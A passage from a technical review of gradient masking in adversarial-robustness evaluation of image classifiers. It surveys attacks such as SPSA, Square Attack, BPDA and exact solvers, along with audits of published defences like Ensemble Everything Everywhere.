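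### Adding adversarial training

Zou and colleagues also combined policy-gradient training with adversarial training and describe the result as two layers of defence, one that disrupts gradients and one that moves the decision boundary. The evidence for the first layer does not hold up. The combined model's accuracy was 48.63% under L2 PGD, but it fell to 22.56% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained supervised network and to 8.49% under max-norm PGD at 16/255, again well inside the L2 budget.

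The second layer has better support. Under AutoAttack, the combined network kept 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.55% for its supervised counterpart, and none of the bundled attacks removed this difference. However, the difference shrank to about one point on the other datasets, with 15.14% against 13.95% on CIFAR-100 and 8.94% against 8.08% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, the combined network also lost 12 points of clean accuracy.

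The longer training may account for some of the CIFAR-10 gain, since the combined network was also trained on far more adversarial examples. Those examples came from FGSM with a budget of 3/255, so neither network trained against a strong attack. Square Attack lowered the combined network's accuracy by another three points after the gradient attacks had finished, which suggests that some gradient masking remained. Pan, however, reports that Square Attack found no further adversarial examples on his networks.

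Disrupting the gradient as a defence also takes more computing time than getting around it. Policy-gradient training took about 300 minutes on one graphics processor, while an attacker could train a supervised network for transfer attacks in about 20 minutes.

### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Catastrophic overfitting mainly affects single-step training, but stronger training attacks can also leave gradients that mislead a tester. TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly and adds a penalty, with weight β, for the largest change an attack can cause in the network's predictions within the budget. Training can lower this penalty by making the network robust or by making the attack's search fail, as in FGSM training.

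*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found gradient masking in some TRADES runs. Whether it occurred depended on batch size, learning rate and β. A TRADES result from one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the architecture is the same. As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to the training images, much as Niu and colleagues did for FGSM training.

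Talluri also describes a diagnostic that Li and colleagues used, the first-order stationarity condition. For a max-norm attack that has reached x′ = x + δ with gradient g, it is

ε‖g‖₁ − δ · g

This value estimates, from the gradient at x′, how much more the attack could gain by moving anywhere else in the budget. It is zero if every pixel value has already moved to its limit in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. A large value means the attack stopped before it converged, for example because it was bouncing between two sides of a ridge. But the value is also near zero if the gradient has vanished, so a tester who relies on it alone could mistake saturation for a successful search.

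### Differentially private training

Private training, which limits what a trained network reveals about any individual training example, can mislead an attack even though it wasn't designed to stop one. The usual algorithm caps the length of each example's weight gradient at C, the clip norm, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum over the batch. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested whether this makes a network robust, as Nurislam Tursynbek and colleagues had suggested for some settings.

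Boenisch and colleagues trained two convolutional architectures on MNIST and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images for each network. With a max-norm budget of 0.3, PGD eventually succeeded on every image for most settings. But on one architecture, with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. The other architecture, LeNet, showed no plateau at the same settings, and more noise made it easier to attack.

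The noise may have caused this by inflating the weights. With σ = 3, C = 10 and a batch of 250 images, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.12 per weight. At the learning rate of 0.05, this noise moves each weight by about 0.006 per update. Over the 12,000 updates in 50 epochs, a weight would drift by about 0.66 if nothing counteracted the noise, compared with 0.07 for C = 1. Large random weights can produce large logits and saturate the softmax. This would explain why only the high clip norm caused a plateau, but not why LeNet had no plateau. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would be a simple way to test this explanation.

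Transferred examples again revealed weaknesses that the direct attack had missed. Boenisch and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than in the opposite direction, the same asymmetry as with the policy-gradient network. They conclude that private networks may be less robust than ordinary ones, and that their apparent robustness came from masked gradients.

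## Checks by gradient-free search, transferred examples and exact solvers

A tester who suspects that a gradient attack has missed adversarial examples can look for them without the target's gradient. Gradient-free search uses only the target's outputs. A transfer attack uses the gradient of another network, and researchers exposed the policy-gradient classifiers this way. An exact solver accounts for every point within the budget, but it works only on some networks.

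### SPSA: slopes from finite steps

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned an optimisation method from 1992 called SPSA into an attack. It estimates the gradient of the logit margin M from pairs of forward passes:

1. Draw n random vectors v, each with d entries of +1 or −1.
2. For each v, compute [M(x + hv) − M(x − hv)] / 2h for a small distance h, and multiply the result by v.
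3. Average the n results, take a step that lowers the margin, and project back into the budget.

If M is linear with gradient g, the quotient in step 2 is v · g. Multiplying it by the entry v_j gives g_j plus a sum of terms g_k v_k v_j, which average to zero over random signs, so the estimate is right on average but noisy. If all components of g have the same size, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(n/d). For a CIFAR-10 image, 128 directions give the right sign for about 58% of the components, and 8,192 directions for about 95%. At two forward passes per direction, 40 steps with 8,192 directions each take 655,360 forward passes per image.

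SPSA works on a model that has no usable derivative. It can also reduce the effect of small ripples in the loss, because h is a finite distance. In the earlier one-pixel example, with loss δ + 0.004 sin(1000δ), the gradient had the wrong sign at 42% of points. With h = 0.01, the ripple moves the estimated slope away from 1 by at most 0.4, so the estimate is positive everywhere.

Uesato and colleagues tested SPSA on a defence that applies JPEG compression, which is not differentiable, to each image before classifying it. Perturbations transferred from the undefended ImageNet classifier left 15% accuracy at a max-norm budget of 2/255, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. PixelDefend, which first rewrites the image to make it more probable under a generative model, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred FGSM at 8/255. Gradients vanish when backpropagated through the rewriting steps, but SPSA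 does not need backpropagation and reduced accuracy to 10%.

When SPSA beats a white-box attack like this, the gradient search has missed adversarial examples that exist. Anyone who can compute gradients can also run SPSA, so the white-box attacker had at least as much information and failed to use it. The cause may be a masked gradient, a poor loss or too few steps, so the tester should rerun the gradient attack with the logit margin and more steps before attributing the failure to the loss surface.

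When a gradient-free attack does no better than a gradient-based one, the result is harder to interpret. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA left 51% accuracy and PGD 47%, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues considered this evidence that PGD is close to optimal on such networks, though "far from conclusive". Their 2019 experiment justifies that caution. They ran SPSA on the network on which untargeted PGD had left 61.1% accuracy. SPSA left 64.9%, and the two attacks usually reached similar margins on the same image. But PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn lowered accuracy to 56.30%. SPSA and untargeted PGD used the same loss, so their agreement was weak evidence about adversarial examples that this loss did not lead to.

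### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check the surprising result that kernel machines, without adversarial training, were more robust than ordinary neural networks. A kernel machine computes its logits as a weighted sum of similarities K(x, x_i) between the input and the training examples. The difference in robustness was up to 40 percentage points on tasks with several classes and up to 70 points on tasks with two. The comparison included a fully connected network and the convolutional networks LeNet-5, which is small, and WideResNet-28-10, which is much larger.

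With one exception, SPSA was weaker than PGD on these models, so the comparison gave no sign of gradient masking. Masking was a reasonable worry because, with a Gaussian kernel, the similarity and its gradient both shrink extremely fast once the input is several kernel widths from the training data.

The exception was random-feature classifiers for the Laplace kernel, where SPSA did better than PGD, so accuracy under PGD overstates their robustness. These classifiers approximate the kernel with random waves cos(w · x). The distribution of w has heavy tails for this kernel, so some waves oscillate very quickly. Each wave contributes at most its fixed amplitude to a logit, but its contribution to the gradient grows with the length of w. A few fast waves can therefore dominate the gradient at a point while hardly affecting the logits over a whole step. Finite differences average out much of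 this fast oscillation, which would explain SPSA's advantage.

### Square Attack and misleading scores

Square Attack, the random search in the AutoAttack bundle, changes a randomly placed square patch of the image at each step and keeps the change if it reduces the true class's lead. Because it moves in jumps, it doesn't need a path along which the lead steadily falls. In the first section's one-pixel example, PGD from the clean image stalled at δ = 0.26, while the adversarial example lay at δ = −1, on the other side of a rise. A search that tries both ends of the range finds it immediately. On the CIFAR-10 model of Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack was much stronger than any of the bundle's gradient attacks.

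The search depends on accurate scores. If confidence rounds to exactly 1 before and after a change, the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence that deliberately misleads the search. It multiplies all the logits by a new random positive factor at each query and returns the resulting probabilities, without ever changing the predicted class.

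Suppose a patch lowers the logit margin from 2.0 to 1.8, but the defense multiplies the margin by 1.0 on the first query and 1.5 on the second. The attacker sees the margin rise from 2.0 to 2.7 and rejects a useful change. If another patch raises the margin to 2.2 and the factor is 0.8, the attacker sees 1.76 and accepts a change that hurts the attack. Dashtbani and colleagues report that varying the factor between queries improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80%.

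Scaling the logits by a random factor leaves every input's label unchanged, so it removes no adversarial examples. A white-box attacker can delete the scaling step. An attack that uses only the predicted label is unaffected by it, although such attacks typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens. Averaging over repeated queries also helps the attacker, but it takes more queries. An attacker who sees at least three accurate probabilities should be able to do better still. The differences between their logarithms are the logit differences times the random factor, so the factor cancels in a ratio such as Croce and Hein's.

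A fixed distortion is easier to defeat. An earlier defence, AAA, reshapes the reported loss into a sine-like curve so that a search gets stuck in its dips. Dashtbani and colleagues get the search out of each dip by reversing its direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of iterations, which raised attack success by more than 35%. Square Attack relies on a model's scores and PGD on its gradients, so each can fail on a model that gives the other good information.

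### What a transferred example proves

A tester can confirm a transferred adversarial example by running the target network on it once and checking that the predicted label is wrong. Wherever the perturbation came from, if it is within the budget and leaves the true class unchanged, the target has an adversarial example at that image. A direct attack that failed on the same image therefore missed an adversarial example. The random directional attack gave the same kind of proof when it started from another network's gradient.

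Whether a transferred example fails depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose both are linear near the image and their margin gradients are at an angle θ. An L2 perturbation along the first model's gradient then lowers the second model's margin by cos θ times as much as the best perturbation of the same length. If cos θ is 0.2, the transfer attack needs a perturbation five times the minimum length. The second model can therefore withstand a transfer attack at four times the minimum length and still be fooled by a much smaller perturbation along its own gradient.

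Uesato and colleagues found a particularly clear case in the winning defence of a 2017 competition, which uses a network to clean each image before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. Perturbations of size 2/255 computed on the classifier alone left accuracy at 75%, almost the same as on clean images. Because the cleaning network is differentiable, they could run PGD through both networks together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

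How much evidence a failed transfer provides therefore depends on the source model. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that adversarial examples transferred weakly between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture, and often better between robust models of different architectures. They also attacked purifiers, which filter, compress or regenerate an image before classification. Many purifiers are random or hard to differentiate, and backpropagation through the diffusion-based ones can exhaust a computer's memory. Perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier that needs relatively little computation fooled the others 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of 4/255. Attacks computed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones.

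Wang and colleagues argue against the common budget of 16/255 because it damages images enough to lower accuracy on many models that share no particular weakness. This matters because they are studying whether defences fail in the same directions. A tester who only wants to know whether adversarial examples exist can also count generic distortions, provided the true class stays recognisable. The tester should still exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack, as Wang and colleagues do.

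### How an exact solver works

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units. An exact solver searches over these patterns instead of moving through pixel space.

Suppose one pixel of an input can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the network has one hidden ReLU unit. The unit receives z = 2δ − 1 and outputs y = max(z, 0), and the logit margin is 0.6 + 0.2δ − y. At δ = 0 the unit is off, so the margin falls as δ decreases. FGSM and PGD started from the clean image both end at δ = −1, where the margin is 0.4. But at δ = 1 the unit outputs 1 and the margin is −0.2, so the network misclassifies the input.

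Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z always lies between l and u (here −3 and 1), the constraints are

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, while setting a = 1 forces y = z and z ≥ 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for the lowest margin that satisfies all the constraints. With a = 0, the lowest margin is 0.4, at δ = −1. With a = 1, the margin is 1.6 − 1.8δ, which reaches its minimum of −0.2 at δ = 1, so the solver returns that point as the adversarial example.

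Branch and bound can avoid trying every pattern. It starts with a quick-to-compute lower bound on the margin. In the example, 0.2δ is at least −0.2 and y is at most 1, so the margin is at least −0.6. A negative bound doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists, so the method splits the problem into "unit off" and "unit on". With the unit off, the bound rises to 0.4, which is positive, so the method discards that branch. It finds the adversarial example in the other. If the constant in the margin were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the lowest margins in the two branches would be 0.7 and 0.1, which would prove that no adversarial example exists.

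With 300 undecided units there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, so a solver must discard branches early to be practical. The problem is NP-hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex, an early solver from 2017, could take a few hours to check a single input on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units.

### How far gradient attacks were from the optimum

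Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to evaluate Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong labels, they used the solver to find, to within 0.001, the smallest max-norm perturbation that produces that label.

The solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on the normally trained network, where the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a second network, trained with PGD, it finished 81 cases, and the attack averaged 0.211 and the true minimum 0.193. On both networks, the optimum improved on the attack by about 11.6% on average. An image with the second network's average distances would look robust when tested with the attack at a budget of 0.2, even though an adversarial example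 exists at 0.193.

In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, a much larger gap than the average. On the adversarially trained network, the gaps for an image of a 9 ranged from 21% to 47%. For that image, gradient descent initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example. It converged to the known optimum when Carlini and colleagues began with a small step towards it, but random first steps hardly helped. They also proved that adversarial training had worked. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can reduce this factor, because the minimums are exact.

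Tjeng and colleagues covered the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The table gives their error rates as robust accuracy. "Certified" means that training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Where the solver ran out of time on some images, the true value is known only to within a range.

| Training and data | Budget | ReLUs | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
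| Certified, MNIST | 0.1 | 4,804 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Certified, MNIST | 0.2 | 4,804 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Certified, MNIST | 0.3 | 4,804 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Certified, MNIST | 0.4 | 4,804 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| Certified, MNIST | 0.3 | 48,064 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.1 | 400 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.1 | 4,804 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% |
| Certified, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 107,496 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

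PGD misses a larger share of vulnerable images at larger budgets. The network for a budget of 0.1 classified 98.11% of clean test images correctly. That figure includes the 2.49% of test images that were vulnerable to attack, and PGD missed about one in nine of those. At a budget of 0.4, the vulnerable share was 22.85%, and PGD missed more than two in five.

Most of the misses were images whose nearest adversarial example was only just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's random starting points. PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to one, and that region is probably small when the misclassified part of the budget is a small area at its edge. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie close to the limit of the budget.

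### Searching where every attack has failed

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested their method, BaB-Attack, on hard instances, which are images that other attacks could not break and a verifier could not prove safe. To find them, they ran two versions of PGD against every wrong class, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack. They passed the surviving images to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes its bounds on graphics processors. They then ran BaB-Attack on each hard instance with a one-hour limit. All six networks in the table were adversarially trained, and the counts are out of 10,000 test images.

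| Network | Budget | Proved robust | Broken by standard attacks | Hard instances | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 |

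BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances. A general-purpose solver with the same time limit broke 56, and Square Attack, with many more steps than usual, broke seven. The standard attacks had therefore missed very few of the adversarial examples that anyone could then find. But 3,112 images remained undecided, so network F's true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 9.00% and 20.81%.

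BaB-Attack searches the branches with the most negative bounds and keeps a pool of near misses from PGD. It compares which units are on or off across these near misses, fixes the states of most units, and frees the units on which the near misses disagree. On network B, the guided search alone broke six images, and adding this local search raised the number to 31. Running PGD again from the same near misses did not help. So on many of the images that BaB-Attack broke, PGD had probably reached roughly the right region but had no downhill path from there to the adversarial example.

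### Networks with adversarial examples hidden on purpose

*SoundnessBench* (2024) does roughly what Tjeng and colleagues had imagined. It trains networks to misclassify specific perturbed inputs chosen in advance, and runs a PGD attack during training so that the finished networks resist it. PGD does not find the planted adversarial examples, so passing a PGD test does not show that a network has none.

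The benchmark tests verifiers, because a bug in the software can make a proof of robustness wrong. Any verifier that declares one of these inputs safe has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023.

The planted adversarial examples are hidden from the attack used in training, but other attacks may find them. *SoundnessBench* recommends checking whether new attacks do and, if so, training new networks against those attacks. Its models and data are small and its tasks synthetic, so it shows that gradient attacks can miss planted adversarial examples but does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such networks.

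### What small networks can say about large ones

The number of ReLUs in a network is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle it. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units. In the network with certified training, an average of only 121 units could switch between active and inactive within the perturbation budget, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In the PGD-trained network, 546 could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 could switch. By 2022, Zhang and colleagues could determine whether an adversarial example existed within the budget for all but one of that network's correctly classified test images, while hundreds of images remained undecided for several adversarially trained networks.

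That largest network classified only 27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. An ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 557,000 ReLUs, and without certified training far more of them are likely to switch. Zhang and colleagues say that the best verifiers of their time could not handle large vision models. Hard cases remain, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both include a version of SoundnessBench because the correct answers to challenging instances in other benchmarks are typically unknown. The 2025 version used a simple feedforward network, and the 2026 version added a residual one.

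The networks that solvers can settle also tend to be ones with few switching units. These networks are nearly linear within the budget, so gradient attacks should do well on them. Similar selection occurs within a single network. Carlini and colleagues' solver timed out on 52 of the 90 cases for the normal network, and the 11.6% gap excludes those cases. The results may therefore overstate how well gradient attacks work.

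Other differences work in the opposite direction. The theorems on random networks suggest that curvature matters less as the number of pixels grows. The largest misses in these experiments also came at MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, many times larger than the 8/255 commonly used for colour photographs. At 8/255, PGD overstated the accuracy of the 107,496-unit network by at most 1.1 percentage points.

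Carlini and colleagues suggest testing defences on small networks, where a solver can prove that a defence fails. A defence that fails on large problems will probably fail on small ones too, but passing on a small network does not show that it will work on a large one.

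## Audits of published defences and attack evaluations

Exact solvers cannot handle most published defences, so researchers test them with stronger attacks. These audits have usually found less robustness than originally reported. In some cases the defence had made the gradient unreliable, and in others the original attack had taken too few steps or optimised the wrong objective.

### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

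*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what the network learns in training. The paper distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradients.

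Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step without a usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the complete defence in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a similar differentiable one when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function g before a classifier f sees it. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 and use the gradient of f at g(x). This gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the original step, because an attack that used the replacement in both passes was far weaker or failed completely against two of the defences.

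Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 0% at a max-norm budget of 0.031. With adversarial training added, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% from adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned less from it. The attack's weakness was already visible in the original results, where examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 80%.

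Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, which makes their gradients stochastic. An attacker can overcome this by averaging gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation). Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

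Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as an optimisation loop that repairs the image. Backpropagating through the loop is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network. The attacker can avoid backpropagating through it by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over z.

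Defense-GAN shows the limits of this approach. It replaces each MNIST digit with a nearby output of a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave alone. The real version finds the nearby output by imperfect gradient descent and disturbed these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues therefore count six defences as completely circumvented and one as partially circumvented. (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives the result as all seven circumvented, which overstates it.)

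BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, which agrees closely with the 10% that SPSA had reached. The two papers whose defences did not obfuscate gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce robustness below what either paper had claimed.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defence papers testing against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using only known techniques, they circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. Most of the defended networks were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

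One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), in which each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. As the input changes, different units enter the top k and the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the logit margin along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A gradient is accurate only on the flat stretch where it is computed, so it gives an attack no useful information about the logits beyond the next jump.

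Their attack averages the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, which takes two million gradients per image. It lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained k-WTA network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and lowered an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. Smoothed PGD with 16 samples per step had left a k-WTA network with 30.7% accuracy, and AutoAttack had left Xiao and colleagues' k-WTA model with 18.50%. These tests may have used different weights, but the results suggest that the measured robustness depended mostly on the attacker's effort.

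Another of the thirteen defences passed its outputs through log(exp(z)), which should return z unchanged. In floating-point arithmetic, this operation made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once it was removed.

A third case involved a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over other classes changes. The gradient was not the main difficulty in attacking it. PGD tends to produce wrong predictions with abnormally high confidence, while Carlini and Wagner's attack stops so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label. The detector could recognise both patterns, and its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits of the attacked image resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the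 detector caught none of the images.

### AutoAttack's re-evaluation

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because designing an attack for each defence takes expert work. They ran it without tuning on 49 deterministic models, and it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The original evaluations overestimated robust accuracy by a median of about four points, but by more than 10 points for 13 models, including more than 30 points for eight.

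Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, as these robust accuracies show.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues, MNIST | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
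| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The targeted ratio loss was the most reliable. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse.

Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients per step, and found lower accuracy than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models that had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

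### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, stacks them into one input, and trains a separate classifier on each of several layers of the network. An operation called CrossMax combines their logits:

1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest logit from all its logits.
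2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest score across the layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. They also showed that an attack starting from a blank image and targeting "cat" produced cat-like features. Attacks on robust networks often do this, so the result seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

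*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested models trained with the official code. The loss surface was covered in large spikes. Fixing the random choices made it smooth but left a significant local minimum. Averaging over the randomness instead revealed a steadier overall slope with small spikes. The table shows the results on 100 test images as the auditors strengthened the attack.

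| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, different step counts and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a separate Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

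For the fourth row, the auditors replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the perturbations on that version and tried them on the real defence. The large drop shows that CrossMax had made existing adversarial examples hard to find. Its third step may be the reason. At any point, the score for a class depends on one layer's logit and the subtracted maxima, so the gradient carries little information about the other layers. If the attack raises the third-highest score above the second, a different layer becomes third and the gradient changes abruptly. A plain average depends on every layer's logit, so the attack can make progress on all layers at once.

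The separate Auto-PGD attack also used the version without CrossMax and averaged 100 gradients per step. It left 16.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starting with a larger budget and shrinking it during the attack lowered this to 15.3%, and running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered it to 13.8%. With only 100 images, a result near 11% has a standard error of about three points, so the small differences between the last few attacks mean little.

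The first version of the audit contained a serious error, which Fort found. The attack ran several stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could grow far beyond 8/255. For the corrected PGD attack, the auditors saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program, a sensible precaution for anyone claiming to have broken a defence.

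### A differentiable front end with a skip connection

Ensemble Everything Everywhere had randomness and an awkward operation that could explain its masked gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found strong masking in a network with neither. They placed a small convolutional network, originally designed for image denoising, in front of a finished classifier. A skip connection carries the input image directly to the front end's output, so the front end only has to compute a correction. They then adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, keeping the classifier frozen.

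The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Each ensemble picks one of three models at random each time it computes a prediction or a gradient.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer with front end | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
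| Ensemble of ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | not run |
| Ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% (with Square Attack) | 74% | 3% |

The BPDA attack used only the classifier's gradients and ignored the front end when computing them. It succeeded in 10 steps, while ordinary PGD failed even with 50. Perturbations computed on the classifier without the front end also worked when transferred to the defended model, so the front end had not made the classifier robust.

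A front end can leave an image almost unchanged and still ruin the gradient. If its output is x + r(x), where r is the correction, then for a single pixel the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by 1 + r′(x). The effect on the gradient therefore depends on the slope of r, not its size. The 1 comes from the skip connection, and a steep correction can outweigh it. If r is the ripple from the earlier one-pixel example, 0.004 sin(1000x), the pixel moves by at most about one brightness step, but the factor often has the wrong sign. This would explain why a fully differentiable network resisted gradient attacks, and why Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, broke the single models.

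The training procedure may have favoured such a correction. The front end could lower its training loss either by undoing the adversarial perturbations or by misleading the PGD attack that produced them. Misleading the attack may have been much easier with tiny weight changes and a frozen classifier. Measuring the derivatives of the correction would test this explanation. Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients for numerical anomalies and found none that could explain the masking.

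The full AutoAttack would have exposed the weakness of the single CIFAR-10 models, because it includes Square Attack, but it did not expose that of the random ensembles. An ensemble may switch models between two queries, so a change in the score can come from the switch rather than from the patch Square Attack has just tried. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, which failed because of the front ends.

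The most extreme result came from an ensemble whose classifiers had received mild adversarial training before front ends were added. Its accuracy was 90.8% after averaged gradient attacks followed by Square Attack, but 18.2% under transferred perturbations. The random ensemble alone did not cause this gap. Boytsov and colleagues built other ensembles from three architectures without front ends, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD.

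### Later re-evaluations

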